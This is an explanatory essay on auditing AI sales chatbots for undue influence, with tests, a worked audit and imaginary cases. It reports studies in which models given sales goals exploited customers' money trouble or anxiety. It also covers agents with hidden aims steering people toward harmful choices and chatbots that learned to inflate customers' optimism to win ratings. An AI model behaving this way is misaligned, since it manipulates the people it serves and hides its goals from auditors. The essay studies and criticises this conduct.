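Commercial law already gives people time to cancel some agreements. The FTC gives people three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, and homeowners get three days to back out of some loans secured on their homes. A law for adaptive selling could extend this principle by considering how much a customer can lose and how much of it she can get back if she changes her mind.

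| Sign-up | What she could lose after changing her mind | What the seller should have to do |
|---|---|---|
| An app at $15 a month | About a month's fee | Tell the truth, get her active agreement before the first charge and make canceling easy |
| A year at a gym, paid in advance | Several hundred dollars | Also offer a full refund for two weeks and check whether some groups cancel unusually often |
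| A high-interest loan | Thousands of dollars, and perhaps her credit record | Also wait a day before completing the deal, check that she can afford it and let a regulator inspect how it trains its software |

Asking the app's users to actively agree before the first charge gives them much of the protection that a review of messages would. A visitor who started her free trial at one in the morning because she was tired gets to decide again a month later, before paying anything. If the company instead charges for a year in advance, users lose that protection, so the company should have to do more, even though the app and the chatbot are the same.

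This approach treats small losses as minor even when a million customers suffer them, so duties should probably rise with the number of customers too. A company with a million subscribers can easily afford to find out which of them regret joining. The approach would also give sellers a reason to make sign-ups look easier to reverse than they are, for example by adding a cancel button that opens a long conversation with another chatbot. And people who think manipulation is wrong in itself will still object to it when customers can get a refund.

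Stakes and reversibility also leave out trust, which mattered most in the old cases. Zac and Gal think lawmakers should seriously consider giving AI intermediaries duties like those of a lawyer or trustee, who must act in the client's interests. Those duties would be too strict for the fitness company's own chatbot, which is in the position of the saleswoman with the dress. But suppose a woman asks a general assistant she uses every day which app is best for her knees. She expects advice, as she would from a lawyer, and if the assistant steers her to whichever company pays the most, it has abused her trust even if she loses only $15.

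## Which tests separate persuasion from undue influence in practice?

The woman with bad knees can't tell from a single conversation whether her assistant recommended the best app for her or the one whose maker paid the most. Someone who can experiment on the assistant is more likely to find out. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 language models as chatbots for invented companies. They asked each model 20 times which of two options it would recommend, without giving it anything to sell. Then they told it to get the customer to take the other option, and checked whether its advice changed.

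In one case, an airline passenger is choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher, and mentions that money is extremely tight. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and cited her lack of money as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they were told to promote. That doesn't prove undue influence, since human salespeople also promote things, sometimes with good arguments. Companies, ethics committees and regulators need several tests to tell persuasion from undue influence, because each test misses something.

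### Seven tests

Some of these tests come from research ethics or its regulators. Where a test is inferred from a named work, that work supplies an argument or a result but doesn't propose the test.

| Test | Question | Origin | How to measure it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the claims true, and does the person learn the important risks and costs? | FDA's advice on advertisements; Mandava and Millum on disclosure | Check the claims, then quiz people on the facts | It misses pressure on people who know the facts |
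| Reasons | Does the message address what matters to her, or weaken her resistance? | Mandava and Millum | Change one detail about her and see how the message changes | The same detail can be both a need and a weakness |
| Disclosure | Would she choose the same if she knew the system's goal, data and method? | Inference from Al and colleagues, who ask whether people would feel alienated from their decision | Explain the system to a random group before they decide | People may ignore the explanation or overreact to it |
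| Distribution | Who supplies the extra sign-ups? | Inference from the results of Williams and colleagues | Estimate uplift separately for different people and times | The records may not show what the affected people share |
| Reversal | Do the added sign-ups end in cancellation or regret more often? | Al and colleagues suggest watching regret and dropouts; singling out the added sign-ups is an inference | Compare random groups over several months | Manipulated people can be content |
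| Refusal | Is it easy to say no, and does the approach then stop? | The Common Rule protects the right to refuse; stopping afterwards is an inference | Have testers refuse, and count the steps and later messages | Some people can't bring themselves to say no |
| Objective | What earns the system a reward? | Inference from Klenk's theory of indifference | Inspect the reward and the training records | A sensible reward can have bad side effects |

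### Checking what the chatbot says

The simplest part of the accuracy test is to compare each claim with the product or the trial protocol. But outright false claims were rare in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. An auditor would have learned more by counting words, because the openly persuasive chatbot wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an ordinary one. The hospital should therefore compare how much its chatbot says about the trial and about the alternatives, and how many warnings it attaches to each.

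To catch omissions, the fitness company can ask a random sample of visitors, just before they sign up, what the app costs and when the first charge comes. If many get this wrong, the message fails the test even if every sentence in it is true. This test won't detect pressure, though. A tired visitor may know what she is agreeing to and agree because she wants the conversation to end.

To detect pressure, the auditor has to find out why a message works. Mandava and Millum advise researchers who use their knowledge of how people decide to ask whether it makes the decision better or worse. Jiang and colleagues turned a similar question into a measurement. They wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." They then counted how often the reply used that sentence as a reason or as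 pressure to take the promoted option, and calculated

targeting = (rise caused by the sales goal among customers with the difficulty) − (rise among customers without it)

A chatbot that used everyone's circumstances equally would score zero. Across the nine open-weight models, the score was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. The models used the circumstances of customers who said they didn't understand the product slightly less than those of customers who said they did.

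The models varied widely. The newest Gemini model in the test scored 21.6 points for money trouble, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored below zero. In one reply, GPT-5.4-mini told a customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was instructed to sell. A company that wants to avoid exploiting people can therefore start with its choice of model.

Software can help review replies. The best detector that Jiang and colleagues trained could tell exploitative sales talk from other sales talk 83% of the time when given both the customer's message and the reply. General-purpose AI models asked to judge the replies were right at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But even the trained detectors missed a larger share of exploitative replies when the customer was in difficulty, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative sentences use much the same words. An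 audit that relies on such software should have people read a sample of the replies to anxious or hard-up customers.

These tests measure what chatbots write, not how customers respond. The customers were invented and got only one reply each, and the sales goal always conflicted with the model's own advice. *CogManip* (2026) covers longer conversations, but uses an AI model as the user to avoid harming real people. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the success of manipulation depends on whether a person changes their mind, which tests with simulated users can't establish.

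### Explaining the system to the people it persuades

The company can run a rough version of the disclosure test without involving customers by writing one sentence that explains why a person is getting this message now. Few companies would want a customer to read "We are writing at one in the morning because people like you agree more often then", whereas "We mentioned knee exercises because you said your knees hurt" is harmless.

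A proper test gives the explanation to real people, and the result depends a good deal on how it is given. "Sponsored" labels made little difference in the book experiment. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a more thorough approach in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, where 488 people asked for advice from an AI system that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some participants used an interface that flagged manipulative wording during the conversation, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it could serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward that aim than other participants' beliefs did.

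Everyone in this experiment talked to a manipulative system, so the results can't show whether the same interface would also put people off honest advice. An audit has to check that, because some people dislike any software that analyzes them. Suppose the fitness company explains its system to everybody, and 10% of those who saw a plain message change their minds, compared with 30% of those who saw the optimized one. The 20-point difference is better evidence about the optimized message than the 30% alone.

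The explanation should also come before people commit. In the book experiment, the debriefing came after participants had chosen their book twice.

### Taking no for an answer

Sales benchmarks tend to treat reluctance as something to overcome. *SmartSalesBench* (2026) tests AI sales agents on simulated smartphone buyers who resist, to find out which tactics work on them. A chatbot that accepted the first "no" would probably score badly. An auditor could use the same simulated buyers but lower an agent's score for each further attempt to sell after a clear refusal.

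When a visitor gives an ambiguous answer such as "I'll think about it", the fitness chatbot could reasonably ask once, before she goes, whether she would like a reminder. If she ignores the question, it should leave her alone.

People don't always refuse when they want to. Mandava and Millum describe a malaria trial in a community where custom requires people to welcome visitors and avoid disappointing them. Medical students went from house to house asking for consent, and some people agreed before the students had finished explaining the study. Some women were reluctant to be interviewed but didn't tell the students, because saying so would have been disrespectful. The students would have passed a test that only checked how they responded to refusals, because people hardly ever refused. A very low refusal rate is a reason to look more closely, and to let people give their answer later, when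 nobody is waiting for it.

### An audit of 20,000 people

Suppose the fitness company randomly shows 10,000 people a plain message and another 10,000 the message its software has learned to send, then waits a few months. These figures are invented.

| | Plain message | Optimized message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People shown the message | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Sign-ups | 400 | 600 | 200 |
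| Canceled | 40 | 160 | 120 |
| Kept | 360 | 440 | 80 |

The manager will see that 27% of people who signed up after the optimized message canceled, compared with 10% for the plain one. But many of the 600 would have signed up after either message, and they dilute the result. The company needs the rate among the people whom only the optimized message brought in:

(160 − 40) ÷ (600 − 400) = 60%

This assumes that the other 400 cancel as often as they would have after the plain message. If the optimized message also made them less committed, so that 60 of them cancel instead of 40, the rate among the added sign-ups falls to 50%. It also falls to 50% if the optimized message put off 50 people who would have joined after the plain one, because it then brought in 250 new people, of whom 125 canceled. Chance adds uncertainty too, and with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from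 about 43% to 77%, which is still far above the 10% for the plain message.

The return rate among the orders an AI agent adds can differ from the overall return rate. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, an AI sales agent, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, another AI agent, human staff on some sites, or no agent. Compared with no agent, Javo raised the conversion rate by 8%, and the return rate was 4.0% instead of 4.1%. If 100 orders became 108, only about 3% of the eight added orders were returned, which is a good result.

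However, the trial's safety rule allowed the overall return rate to rise by half a percentage point. An overall rate of 4.6% would barely have triggered the rule, yet it would mean that about 11% of the added orders were returned, more than two and a half times the usual rate. This estimate is rough because the 8% also covers bookings and sales leads. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and does not claim to have had independent statistical review or outside ethics approval.

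The fitness company also has to find out who its 200 added customers are, because an ordinary-looking average can come largely from a small group, as with the anxious 5% of visitors. It can repeat the calculation for different hours, devices and lengths of visit. But if it compares 100 groups that don't really differ, about five will look unusual by chance at the usual 5% threshold. It should therefore search for suspicious groups in half of its data and check them in the other half.

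### Contented customers and honest regret

A low reversal rate wouldn't have shown that the optimized message persuaded people legitimately. A subscriber may be happy with her app for years without finding out that her health insurer offers a similar one for free, and that the chatbot had learned not to mention it.

People can be pleased with a system that misled them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with an AI agent. In the financial scenarios, those who talked to agents with hidden aims switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time, compared with 28% or 36% for a neutral agent (the paper gives both figures). Yet 79% to 87% of them found the manipulative agents helpful. The neutral agent was rated higher, at 97.5%, but a company that had only the manipulative one would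 probably consider 80% a very good result.

Satisfaction ratings are more informative once people know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after learning the outcome. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one or the other for products that had to meet a requirement, such as a particular screen resolution. People initially rated the chatbots 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether their product met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's barely changed, at 3.71. The regret rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

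But regret can follow honest persuasion too. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

Even the 60% in the audit could have an innocent explanation. If the optimized message said "try it for a month and cancel if you don't like it", it would attract undecided people, and many of them would cancel. The company can check what they did between signing up and canceling. Someone who tried six workouts first was testing the app, but if a customer signed up at one in the morning and canceled at breakfast without opening it, she probably regretted the decision, and the company should ask her why she signed up.

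### Choosing a reward

In the earlier example of the false deadline, rewarding kept sign-ups was enough to make the system choose the honest message. In the audit it isn't, because kept sign-ups rise from 360 to 440. The company gains 80 lasting customers, and another 120 people have to undo a decision. A reward can count both:

score = kept sign-ups − *w* × canceled sign-ups

Here *w* is the harm of a canceled sign-up relative to the benefit of a kept one. The plain message scores 360 − 40*w* and the optimized one 440 − 160*w*, so the plain message wins if *w* is more than two-thirds. At *w* = 1, for example, it wins 320 to 280. A company could argue for a smaller *w* if customers can cancel in a few seconds before paying anything, but *w* should be much larger for a product that costs people a lot before they can cancel.

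This retention score also gives the company a reason to hide the cancel button, because customers who can't find it count as retained, as do those who have forgotten they are paying. The company should therefore also ask a random sample of subscribers whether they would sign up again, and base part of the system's reward on their answers.

Another option, used by Liang and colleagues, is to have a customer rate the chatbot after she learns how her purchase turned out. If she rates it immediately, she is partly predicting the outcome, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by making her too optimistic. Once she knows the outcome, exaggeration no longer helps. This works well when the outcome is whether a television has the right screen, but badly for a drug trial, where a patient's outcome depends heavily on luck. It also wouldn't reveal that a satisfied customer had signed up under pressure.

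If honesty is only one term in a reward score, enough extra sales can outweigh a lie. It is safer to require every message to be accurate and respect refusals, and to make only messages that meet those requirements eligible for the reward. This may only slightly reduce sales performance. Javo's training included examples that taught it not to invent discounts or make claims missing from the catalog. According to Tannenbaum, a version trained without those examples scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark, at 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01. But on a separate test of following store policy and completing customers' tasks, that version succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 73% for the version trained with them.

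An AI sales agent can also push for a sale without making sure the product suits the buyer. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, argues that a good sales agent should recommend buying nothing if nothing fits. In a small pilot with five invented shoppers, a model proposed a next step to all five when told to act as a sales representative, and to two when acting as a general assistant. In each role, it made a clear and correct product choice for only three of them. Five cases prove very little, but they show why a reward for moving customers toward a purchase shouldn't replace one based on whether the product was right for them.

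Companies still need to audit a chatbot after changing its training. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training of their chatbots, harmful behavior fell only a little, but the chatbots did better on standard safety tests. A company that relied on those tests would have overestimated how much of the problem it had solved.

Outsiders have a harder time because they can't easily work out a system's objective from its conversations. When Jiang and colleagues told chatbots to hide their sales goal, two human readers could tell whether a push came from such a goal only 56% and 66% of the time. The researchers suggest platforms could require companies to register their chatbots' commercial goals so an auditor could look them up. The register would also need to include the reward used in training, because a system can learn to push people without any written instruction.

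### Four cases

The tests don't always agree, so it helps to compare imaginary cases. The free-trial chatbot uses the optimized message from the audit. Everything in the message is true, but the chatbot has learned to send it after midnight. The cancer chatbot is rewarded for enrollment and has learned to mention the scans but not the two hospital days a week. A clinic's software sends vaccination reminders when each patient is most likely to book, which for one woman is her lunch break. A cancer charity's software has learned that a donor gives most around the anniversary of her mother's death, so it writes to her then.

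| Test | Free-trial chatbot | Cancer-trial chatbot | Vaccination reminder | Charity appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Reasons | Fails, because it waits until people are tired | Fails, because it avoids the patient's likely objection | Passes, because she has time to book | Unclear, because her grief may be why she gives |
| Disclosure | Probably fails | Probably fails | Probably passes | Unclear |
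| Who is added | Mostly late-night visitors | Patients who would mind the hospital days | Mostly people who forget | Mostly bereaved donors |
| Reversal | 60% of the added sign-ups | Too late once a patient has taken the drug | Impossible, so ask about regret | Rare, because few donors want a refund |
| Refusal | Passes if it stops after a "no" | Fails if it invites him again | Passes if she can turn it off | Passes if she can turn it off |
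| Reward | Sign-ups | Enrollment | Vaccinations | Donations |

Shen and colleagues separate identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong, and a similar separation helps when the tests conflict. The distribution and reversal tests are best used to find messages an auditor should examine, since neither can condemn or clear a message by itself. A system with a poor objective should be audited more often, but it may still produce good messages, like the one about knees. A message that fails the accuracy or refusal test should be stopped, whatever the other results. If a message is true and people can easily refuse it, the decision should rest on the reasons and disclosure tests.

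In the cancer trial, accuracy has to outweigh even the patients' satisfaction. Even if nearly all of them later say they are glad they joined, each agreed without hearing about the hospital days, and the next patient may regret joining. The hospital should stop the chatbot, change its reward and tell those already enrolled what it left out.

The free-trial chatbot's message is accurate and brought in 80 extra lasting customers, which suggests legitimate persuasion, but its timing suggests undue influence. The company can resolve this with little loss by sending the same message at noon and accepting any drop in sign-ups, even though some of those customers would have stayed.

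Suppose the vaccination reminder software starts texting parents at night about children who died of measles, because those texts lead to more bookings. The stories are true and vaccination protects other people's children too, but the texts work by frightening parents when they are least able to think clearly. By Mandava and Millum's standard, the clinic might justify this in an outbreak after ordinary reminders had failed, but not in a normal year without first trying daytime reminders and shorter waits for appointments.

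Patients can also ask to be pressured. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people seek out persuasion from services such as weight-management programs. If a woman tells a clinic to keep reminding her until she books, the clinic respects her wishes by sending another message after she says "not today". She should still be able to change her mind and stop the reminders.

The charity is the hardest case, because remembering her mother may be why the donor wants to give. A low refund rate is almost no evidence either way, and the auditor can't tell from the message whether the charity is honoring her grief or using it. The deciding test here should be disclosure. At a quieter time of year, the charity can ask donors whether they would like to hear from it around the anniversary of a death. If it is reluctant to ask because it expects many to say no, it shouldn't be writing to them then.
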